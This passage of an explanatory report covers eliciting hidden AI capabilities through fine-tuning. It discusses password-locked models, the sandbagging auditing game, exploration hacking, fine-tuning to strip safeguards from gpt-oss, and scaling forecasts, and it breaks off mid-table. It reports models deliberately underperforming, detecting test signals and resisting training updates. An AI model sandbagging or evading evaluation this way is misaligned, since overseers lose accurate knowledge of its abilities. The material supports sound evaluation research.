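Critics of the hypothesis point out that some abilities keep improving long after the format is right. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Raghavendra and colleagues in which a model's formatting and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while its reasoning kept improving with more data. Researchers disagree in a similar way about reinforcement learning. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes some results in which reinforcement learning makes a model find good answers more often without adding new ways of reasoning, and others in which long enough training produces strategies that the base model lacked. Both disputes are mainly about long training. Short training could still reveal abilities, but the disputes suggest that an evaluator who stops after 100 examples may underestimate a model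 that has to reason at length.

### What the evaluator has to supply

Supervised fine-tuning requires correct demonstrations, which a person or another model can easily write for common tasks. But few people may be able to write them for the tasks that worry evaluators most, and the developer's service may block training on those demonstrations. This is why the access scheme that Charnock and colleagues proposed specifies fine-tuning without filters.

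Reinforcement learning requires a scorer instead, such as a program that runs the model's code and checks the output. The evaluator does not need to know how to solve the problem, only how to recognise a solution. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each problem, and the software compares each answer's score R_i with the others:

advantage of answer i = (R_i − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

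Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. When every answer in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average and writes 16 answers to it, all 16 will be wrong about 98% of the time.

An evaluator with only ordinary fine-tuning access can approximate reinforcement learning through expert iteration, which involves collecting answers from the model, scoring them, training the model on the best ones and repeating. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that this worked well on some tasks, though they think eliciting complex behaviour might require the expertise of the leading developers.

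A custom loss function requires control of the training procedure. In the same study, Greenblatt and colleagues modified direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The standard version treats a narrow win and a clear win alike. They multiplied each pair's loss by the difference between the two scores, so that clear wins counted for more, and training went somewhat faster. A service that offers only the standard loss would not allow this change. The final results in their tests were much the same either way, which suggests that evaluators would lose little without this particular loss.

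| Type of fine-tuning | What the evaluator supplies | What the developer must allow | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Correct demonstrations | Training on the evaluator's examples | The demonstrations are poor, or the model can't imitate them |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems and a scorer | Repeated sampling, scoring and training | The model never produces a good answer, or the scorer rewards a bad one |
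| Custom loss | A formula, with demonstrations or scores | Control of the training procedure | The evaluator chooses a loss that trains the wrong behaviour |

### Models with a known hidden ability

When training fails to improve a model, an evaluator normally can't tell whether the training method failed or the model lacked the ability. To test the method, researchers need a model that is known to have an ability but doesn't show it. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

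The researchers started with a capable model of about 7 billion parameters and, for most tasks, improved it with further training. They also trained a much weaker model to attempt the same tasks. They then trained the capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and to copy the weak model's answers when it didn't. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts without the password contained a wrong one, so the model had to learn the right sentence. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when the password was in the prompt.

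| Task | Capable model | Weak model it copied | Problems | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 | Often one, for most of the hidden performance |
| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 | Often one, for most of the hidden performance |
| Explaining faults in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 | Few, but the score stayed below the level with the password |
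| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 | A few hundred, for most of the hidden performance |

On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The researchers explain the multiple-choice result by saying that a single letter gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise, which fits the two-writer picture.

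Training a model on one category of mathematics problem also restored its performance on the others. When the researchers locked one model on both code and mathematics, training on demonstrations of either improved its performance on both. Training on one subject still helped with others when each had its own password, though less evenly on the exam questions. An evaluator with examples from only part of a field may therefore learn something about a model's abilities in the rest.

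One objection is that a lock made by fine-tuning is shallow, so more fine-tuning can easily break it. In support of this, training on the weak model's own answers slightly improved the locked model on two of the four tasks, which suggests that almost any training weakened the lock a little. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for only a small part of the recovery. They also trained small models (18 million parameters) from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers, with the lock already in the training data. These models could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked after their initial training. The result is reassuring, although this toy task is much simpler than the abilities that evaluators test for.

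The study shows that fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability, but not that a determined evaluator with only prompts would have missed it. Its models were not built to resist clever prompts, and the researchers warn against using them to judge prompting methods.

### Poor demonstrations and weak rewards

Fine-tuning was much less effective when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older and less capable model. The locked models did better than Llama-7B but often fell well short of their performance with the password, and adding more demonstrations of the same quality did not close the gap. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The researchers conclude that a low score after such training may partly reflect the earlier model's limits.

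Correct demonstrations can also be hard for a model to imitate. When the task was explaining faults in code, training on the reference explanations never brought the model up to its performance with the password. Training on answers from the strong model that the researchers had used to make the lock worked much better. An outside evaluator wouldn't have those answers, since getting them would require the unlocked model.

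Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining faults, but did worse on mathematics. In each of 50 rounds of expert iteration, the locked model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64. This works if some of the 640 are right. A model that copies Pythia-1B almost never solves a mathematics problem, so there was little to reward. When the locked model copied a program that produced random tokens, training found no good behaviour to reinforce. Training on a few mediocre demonstrations first often made reinforcement learning faster and more successful.

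The scorer can also be the problem. In one experiment, the researchers scored code with ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of checking whether it worked. Training went faster at first. Performance eventually got worse because the highest-rated code was not always correct, but an evaluator who watched only the ratings would have seen steady progress.

### Comparing fine-tuning with other methods

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It used both password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, whose training diverts their activations so that they can't produce a coherent answer without the password. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, prompting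 and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but steering could not. When the task was writing code, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

For multiple-choice questions, a good prompt could be enough. Fine-tuning had the clearest advantage on tasks that needed a long, working answer, such as code, and many of the tasks that matter for safety are of this kind.

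Le and colleagues disagree about steering. Their method sets one component of the activations to a chosen value instead of adding to it:

new h = h − (h·v)v + t v

Here h is the model's activation, v is a unit vector that separates honest answers from deliberately poor ones, and t is the component along v when the model answers honestly. The first two terms remove the current component along v, and the third replaces it with the honest value.

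On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% of the gap for one version of Mistral-7B and 94% for another, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. As the researchers moved the component from its locked value towards its honest one, accuracy stayed low for a little over half the distance, then rose sharply. This supports the idea that the ability remains intact and that something like a switch controls whether the model uses it.

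Evaluators would find the method harder to use than these figures suggest. They would need access to activations and some examples of the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues got their examples by unlocking password-locked models with the password, which an evaluator wouldn't have. The direction they found for one way of hiding an ability did not work for another, so an evaluator would also need examples suited to the way the model hides its ability. The method failed on circuit-broken models, which divert their activations again at every token.

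In these experiments the researchers knew which model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested evaluators who didn't know. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a blue team had to find those two. With 160 person-hours for prompting, reading transcripts and examining activations, the blue team correctly classified one of the five.

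The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. For each model and test, it trained the model repeatedly on a single transcript of Claude Opus solving a problem and kept the version with the highest score. This brought out the full hidden performance of a model called Cedar, which the team had missed in the first round. A second model, Oak, underperformed only on a hacking test that involved tools. The team ran out of time to set up training for that test, but when the researchers trained Oak on it after the game, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

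Even with fine-tuning, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly, because some honest models improved as well. Training was much more reliable for revealing the models' abilities than for identifying which models had been hiding them. Keeping the best-scoring version may also have exaggerated some gains, since it favours lucky runs.

The results depended on the choice of demonstrations. Training the models to stop refusing did not help, because the underperforming models weren't refusing. Training on a different test from the one in question worked for Cedar, which held back on many tests, but not for Oak, which held back on one. Oak performed normally on its other tests, so examples from those tests gave it nothing to unlearn. Unlocking did spread between subjects in the password study, but there the researchers had locked the model on all the subjects they compared.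 An evaluator looking for one dangerous ability should therefore use demonstrations of that ability.

### Estimating what unseen prompts could bring out

Most users can only type prompts, but they will go on inventing new ones after the evaluation ends.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model can help to estimate what unseen prompts would bring out. They used eight methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of potentially dangerous biology, saving several copies as they went, which gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's parameters or activations. They measured recovery by accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

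On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much ability as the best of the five prompting methods. The researchers also ran a stricter test with a private UK AI Security Institute prompting method that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this method on 60 of the 65 models, so an evaluator who used the fine-tuned score as a cautious estimate of what the method could achieve would have underestimated it on only five.

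However, the estimate can be far too high. The original model scored 70%. One suppressed version scored 26%, which rose to 28% with the best prompting method and to 66% with the best change to the model. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, 66% is a poor forecast of what users will get out of it, but if the company plans to publish the parameters, 66% is much more relevant than 28%. The higher figure is still useful to a company that keeps the model on its servers, because it shows that the knowledge is still in the model and that only the suppression keeps users from reaching it.

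Milder changes were more useful for prediction. Training on unrelated text and removing some of the model's parameters both tended to recover more knowledge from models that were also more vulnerable to prompts. This relationship was weaker, but still present, for the institute's private method. When Che and colleagues predicted the worst result from prompting, including results from changes to the model modestly improved the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83, with four predictors in each case. An evaluator who has fine-tuning access should still test prompts.

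The fine-tuned score is an estimate that may understate a model's ability, since better training might recover more, and on a few models a prompt did better than fine-tuning. All 65 models came from the same fairly small original model, so the ratio of 64 to 65 may not hold for larger models or for abilities other than answering biology questions.

### Whether a model can resist the training

Testing a model by fine-tuning it assumes that the model can't do much to influence its own training. This is fair for supervised fine-tuning, where the evaluator supplies the answers. But in reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so it could avoid learning a skill by never showing it.

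In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues studied whether models can do this. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on certain tasks, then tried to restore the ability with reinforcement learning.

On a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, a model that the researchers had only told to underperform recovered its normal performance within 100 training steps, while one they had trained to underperform kept its score low for more than 500.

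Whether reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy depended more on how the model underperformed than on how consistently it did so. On biology questions with four options, one model's strategy was to give wrong answers and another's was to always pick the shortest option. Reinforcement learning raised the first model's accuracy from 25% to over 50%. The second did not improve, although it followed its strategy only about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first. A model that picks randomly among the wrong answers will sometimes choose the right one by mistake, and training then rewards that choice. A model that follows a fixed rule tends to give the same answer every time, so all its answers to a question get the same score and GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, has nothing to learn from.

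The researchers also made models that underperformed only when they noticed signs of a test. In one experiment, the sign was a line of code that loads Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The model passed about 65% of coding tests without that line and about 20% with it. In its private reasoning, the model considered whether a safety team was evaluating it, but the code it wrote looked like an honest attempt with a few bugs. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the score of a weakly trained version, while the score of a strongly trained version stayed about the same. In another experiment, a model with a search tool got better at answering biology questions when there was no sign of a test and worse when there was one, even though training rewarded correct answers in both cases.

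These results are very different from those of Greenblatt and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning usually succeeded. The main difference is how the models failed. A password-locked model copied a weak model, which was sometimes right by luck, and training could reinforce those correct answers. Jang and colleagues' models reasoned about how to fail and followed a strategy, so they produced far fewer correct answers to reinforce.

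Supervised fine-tuning overcame the resistance. In the biology experiment with the search tool, 10 training steps on correct examples raised accuracy in the test condition from 80% to 98%. On coding, even the strongly trained model recovered after about 100 steps. The coding examples came from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers kept only the good ones. This partly addresses the worry about poor demonstrations, since a weaker model's answers can be useful if it sometimes solves the problem and the evaluator can pick out the correct answers.

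Other findings would help an evaluator who can only use reinforcement learning. A second AI model that read the answers could tell deliberate underperformance from real inability fairly reliably. Adding small random changes to the parameters sometimes improved a model that was holding back, but only worsened one that was trying. Training was also harder to resist on tasks with many separate tests than on multiple-choice questions, because different answers passed different tests and training could reward the better ones. An evaluator designing a scorer should therefore give partial credit where possible.

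It is less clear whether models would resist training without being taught to. Jang and colleagues gave 12 leading models files that described a training process and its consequences, and another model judged their reasoning. In 17.9% of trials with the least information, and 23.3% of those with the most, the judge found that the model had underperformed to avoid a training update. When the researchers put the information in the system prompt instead, such behaviour was rare unless they also encouraged strategic thinking. The audit did not involve training the models, so it shows that some of them will reason about resisting and sometimes act on it, but not that they could keep resisting for hundreds of training steps.

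For now, an evaluator should treat a failed reinforcement learning run much like a long series of failed prompts. The failure makes it less likely that the model has the ability, but a model that avoids good answers and one that can't find them will both fail to improve. Failure after supervised fine-tuning on correct examples of the same task is considerably stronger evidence that the ability is missing, because every model in these experiments that was holding back improved with this training. However, the researchers built all those models to hold back, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might be harder to train out of it. Supervised fine-tuning is also least useful for abilities beyond what any person or weaker model can demonstrate. For those, evaluators have to rely on reinforcement learning, the kind of training a model can most easily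 resist.

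## Telling an ability that was hidden from one that was taught

The main objection to using fine-tuning as evidence of a hidden ability is that training can add abilities as well as reveal them. If an evaluator trains a model to write exploits and it then writes them, the training may have created the ability the evaluator reports. The developer could fairly reply that the model it built can't write exploits.

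*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as raising the likelihood of behaviour the model could already reach, and creation as expanding what the model can reach. The training method alone doesn't show which has happened. Training on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, and reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do.

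The boundary is also a matter of degree. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts can in some sense already solve it, and a model may have every skill a task needs without ever having combined them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines teaching and elicitation. In practice, an evaluator can look at how many examples the model needed, whether the improvement carries over to other tasks, and what the same training does to a model that lacks the ability.

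### Learning curves and transfer

To see how quickly a model improves, an evaluator can train copies of it on 1, 5, 20 and 100 examples and plot the scores. If the ability was hidden, the score should jump early and then level off, as it did for most of the password-locked models. If the training is teaching something new, the score should rise more slowly and keep rising.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measured this difference for individual facts. The researchers trained a language model to match medical terms with their codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of abnormalities seen in patients. The model already had latent knowledge of the right code for some terms. Early in training, it learned these at 21.1% per epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 9.7% for the rest. By epoch 10 it had stopped improving on the terms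 it partly knew, but it was still learning the others through epoch 20. An evaluator could use a twofold difference in speed to compare large groups of facts, but couldn't infer much from it about any single fact.

A few examples can teach a model more when the tasks have more in common. Twenty medical codes give a model almost no help with the twenty-first, so a model that gets other codes right after training on twenty must have learned them before that training. But if one trick solves every problem in a test, a single example may be enough to teach it.

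For this reason, evaluators should also test the trained model on tasks unlike its examples. Suppose a model trains on worked attacks against websites and then gets much better at breaking ciphers. The examples didn't contain the methods it now uses, so it probably knew them before training. The improvement could still come from something more general, such as learning to check its work or format its answer correctly. A control model helps measure how much of the gain comes from such general improvements.

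### A worked example with a control model

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 problems and it solves 5. After training on 20 worked examples, it solves 60 out of 100 new problems. The evaluator then repeats the procedure with a control model known to lack the ability.

| | Before training | After 20 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Control model | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

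The control's gain is an estimate of what 20 examples can teach, including the answer format. Subtracting it leaves

(60 − 5) − (15 − 5) = 45 points

If both models learn equally well from the examples, about 45 of the 55 points come from an ability that the tested model already had. With 100 problems in each test, and treating the four scores as independent, the standard error is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95) / 100] ≈ 0.068

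which gives a 95% interval of roughly 32 to 58 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

A better objection is that the two models may not learn equally well. Larger models often learn more from the same examples. If the tested model learns k times as much as the control, the hidden part of the gain is 55 − 10k points. That is still 25 points when k is 3, and it reaches zero only when k is 5.5. The evaluator could estimate k by teaching both models a skill that neither could have seen before, such as arithmetic in a made-up notation, and comparing their gains.

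The evaluator also needs a reason to believe that the control lacks the ability. Its 5% score isn't enough, because the tested model scored the same. A control is more convincing if the evaluator knows what was in its training data, or if it is so weak on related tasks that nobody would expect it to have the ability. The control also needs room to improve, because the evaluator can't measure how much the examples teach a model that already scores 97%.

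### What the same training did to honest models

Taylor and colleagues' auditing game tests this reasoning, because the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. The red team trained its two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both were password-locked, so the researchers could measure how much ability was hidden in each. The rules required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test.

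The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama with 300 extra layers that passed their input through unchanged. These brought it to 73 billion parameters without making it more capable.

The blue team could use its own copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a control because it knew that copy was honest. It trained on only one demonstration at a time because it expected this to improve honest models less than longer training would. It had no time to train Yew, or to train any model on hacking or noughts and crosses, so the researchers produced those results after the game. The table gives some results from both stages. The fifth column shows the gain after subtracting the control's gain on the same test,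 as in the worked example, and the last column shows how much the password restored.

| Model and test | Before | After one demonstration | Gain | Gain minus control's gain | Hidden, according to the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75% | 92% | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 59% | 28 | 24 | 27 |
| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 54% | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 64% | 36 | 32 | 13 |
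| Baobab (honest), science questions | 55% | 65% | 10 | 4 | None |
| Yew (honest), science questions | 26% | 35% | 9 | 3 | None |
| Baobab (honest), noughts and crosses | 28% | 98% | 70 | 67 | None |
| Maple (honest), noughts and crosses | 5% | 59% | 54 | 51 | None |

On these three tests, the subtraction gives a result within 8 points of what Cedar was hiding, and it reduces the honest models' gains on science questions to almost nothing. During the game, however, the blue team was still 90% confident that Baobab was sandbagging on that test after seeing it gain 10 points. The control had gained 6 points from the same kind of training, so most of Baobab's improvement was to be expected.

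Noughts and crosses shows how the method can fail. The computer opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every time by copying the moves in the demonstration. That one example taught the whole task, but the control couldn't show this because it was already winning or drawing 97% of its games.

Oak's result is harder to interpret. Training raised its hacking score by 36 points, although the password restored only 13. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 56% on this test, while Oak scored 41% even with the password, so the red team's training seems to have damaged the ability as well as hiding it. When the researchers gave the original Llama the same kind of training, it reached 63%, close to Oak's 64%. The demonstration therefore probably restored an old ability more than it taught a new one. This explanation also fits how Oak usually failed. It often put the wrong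 label on its commands, so the tools couldn't read them, and a single correct transcript would have shown it the right label. An evaluator could correctly report that Oak could solve 64% of the problems, but not that it had been hiding all 36 points.

The results for Yew suggest how noisy these comparisons are. Yew had the same abilities as the control, but training improved its score on reasoning puzzles by 6 points, compared with 10 for the control, and didn't improve its programming score, while the control gained 8. The researchers used different learning rates for the two models, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't conclude much from a difference of less than about 10 points in a single training run.

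The blue team had no training results for Yew and finished the game 95% confident, wrongly, that the model was sandbagging, largely because it was so weak for its apparent size. Comparing gains from training avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on guessing how good a model of that size should be.

Transfer between tests did not separate the honest models from the others. Cedar gained 17 points on hacking after training on a single science question, but this is not clear evidence of a hidden ability, because the control also improved on a test it was not trained for. The control gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles after the blue team trained it on a programming problem, as much as it gained from training on a reasoning puzzle.

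Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on demonstrations of the test itself where feasible. This makes sense for measuring capability, because the evaluator doesn't need to know why the score was low. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust the model. A model that needed help with the answer format might show the same gain as one that was failing on purpose, but only deliberate failure is a reason to doubt a model's results on other tests.

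### Knowledge that a model never learned

A model may also lack knowledge because its training data never contained it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with models that had learned the knowledge and then had it suppressed. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed text related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Other models trained on the unfiltered text, and the researchers then used circuit breaking to suppress the knowledge in some of these.

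O'Brien and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, which took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The two kinds behaved very differently, and the filtered models substantially resisted the training throughout. Earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

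The difference was even clearer when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly got better at questions about biological threats, while the filtered models did not improve at all. Those articles can't have taught the circuit-broken models much specialised virology, so the knowledge must have survived the suppression.

Evaluators with fine-tuning access could use the same test. If a model's score on a dangerous subject rises after training on unrelated text, the training almost certainly revealed knowledge the model already had. If the score stays the same, the evaluator learns less, because some suppression survives unrelated training, as Oak's did.

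The filtered models lacked facts, but could still read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering therefore doesn't protect against a user who can supply the missing information, for example by giving the model a search tool. The researchers point out that such a user could also search for the information directly, which limits how much the model helps.

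A higher score doesn't always mean that a model has more of the ability, whether hidden or taught. On the multiple-choice test that the researchers started from, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model never saw the options together. Even so, when they trained some models on deliberately false biology to make them worse, the filtered models' scores often went up. False statements can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting clues in the questions. An evaluator who saw the same rise after training a model on correct biology might well have reported a dangerous ability. Tasks with open-ended answers are less vulnerable to this kind of error.

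It isn't clear how far these results apply to the leading models. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the public version of the test, and the researchers did not try to compete with the best models of its size. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI's filtering of its gpt-oss models seems to have been ineffective, and that developers publish too little about their filters to allow a precise comparison. OpenAI reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets, but gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not reduced the biology data in the same way. A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks the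 knowledge.

### When users can do the training themselves

The difference between hidden and taught abilities matters most for a model that stays on the developer's servers and can't be trained by users. Users might find a prompt that brings out a hidden ability, but they can't add a new one by changing the model's parameters (its weights). If the developer sells fine-tuning or publishes the weights, or if someone steals them, other people can train the model too. The risk then includes any ability a realistic attacker could add, and the evaluator mainly needs to know how much time, data and skill that would take.

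Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make the process burdensome. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

OpenAI tried to estimate this risk before it released gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

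They began with reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and with a little tuning the model did as well as before on general benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

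The researchers compared the trained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a helpful-only version of o3. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold for biology, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but at least one of the others came close on three of the tests.

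Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline of 20%. By the definitions above, much of this improvement was elicitation. But the source of the improvement made no difference to the decision to release the model, because anyone who downloaded gpt-oss could remove its refusals and give it a browser.

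The gains in cybersecurity were much smaller. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges and tested it on harder, professional-level ones they had held out. Its score rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of cases. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon, which gpt-oss's earlier training had already targeted.

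The researchers also tried demonstrations from a stronger model and had gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither raised the score by more than four points. Repeated attempts were more promising for an attacker. The researchers estimated that with 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge, the model would solve 75% of them. Making that many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

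As an outside check, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. These results are slightly more worrying than those from OpenAI's own tests, and they show that the ranking depends on the choice of test. SecureBio's tests did not cover Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after the analysis was finished.

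The weakest point of the study is that OpenAI did the training itself. SecureBio's tests could show what the trained model could do, but not whether better training would have made it more capable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their datasets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try to put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI has published the original weights, so outsiders can try the training themselves, but few have a comparable budget or OpenAI's training software. As with prompting, the result is a lower bound on what the model could do.

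The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. OpenAI did not give those models the same training, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

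That conclusion applies only to the models of mid-2025. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass a comparison with earlier ones while the total risk keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider what a model could do in absolute terms.

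## Using model families to predict larger models

If a model writes a working exploit in 12% of attempts, that result alone doesn't show whether a model trained with ten times as much computing power would succeed in 15% or 60%. An evaluator who can also test two smaller models built the same way can see how quickly the success rate rises with computing power and extend the trend to the larger model.

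Forecasts like this are most useful before a developer trains a model, when the model can't be tested yet. The UK government's 2023 list advises developers to test a planned model's predecessors first, to learn how dangerous capabilities grow with size, and then to test checkpoints during training to see whether the forecast was wrong. If a finished model scores far below the trend from smaller models in its family, the evaluator also has a reason to check for sandbagging.

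The models in a family should differ in only one respect. Bucknall and Trager give the example of models that differ in size but share a training procedure and dataset. If the largest had also trained on more computer code, an evaluator couldn't tell how much of its skill at writing exploits came from its size. Size itself can also be misleading. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, 300 of one model's layers did nothing.

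Forecasters therefore usually compare models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training them. For an ordinary language model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, this is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

Training a model with 12 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^22 operations. Larger training runs usually use both more parameters and more text, so the models in such a family share a training recipe and differ in scale.

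### Scaling laws for loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or performance to its size, data or training compute. A common form for loss is

L(C) = L0 + aC^(−b)

L0 is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other term shrinks as compute grows. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute multiplies that term by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which removes 11% of it. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line that a forecaster can extend:

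log(L − L0) = log a − b log C

The curve has three unknowns, L0, a and b, so the evaluator needs at least three models to fit it and a fourth to check it.

The small models also have to be well tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size before picking the best. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 they could see one, but they needed 256 to forecast accurately. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

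An outside evaluator usually can't see how carefully the developer tuned each model. If the developer tuned the main model well and the small ones badly, the small ones will underperform, and performance will appear to improve faster with size than it really does.

Forecasts also get less certain the further they extend beyond the data. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues repeated their estimate with different samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, mainly because the estimates of L0 varied widely. They also compared two model designs. One looked better at every size they tested, and whether they predicted that the other would eventually overtake it depended on whether they assumed that both designs had the same L0.

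### A worked forecast of task success

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but evaluators want to know whether it can do a particular task. Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The usual formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β log10 C)))

The curve becomes a straight line if the evaluator replaces each success rate with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose three models in a family have these results:

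| Training compute (operations) | Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2% | 0.020 | −3.89 |
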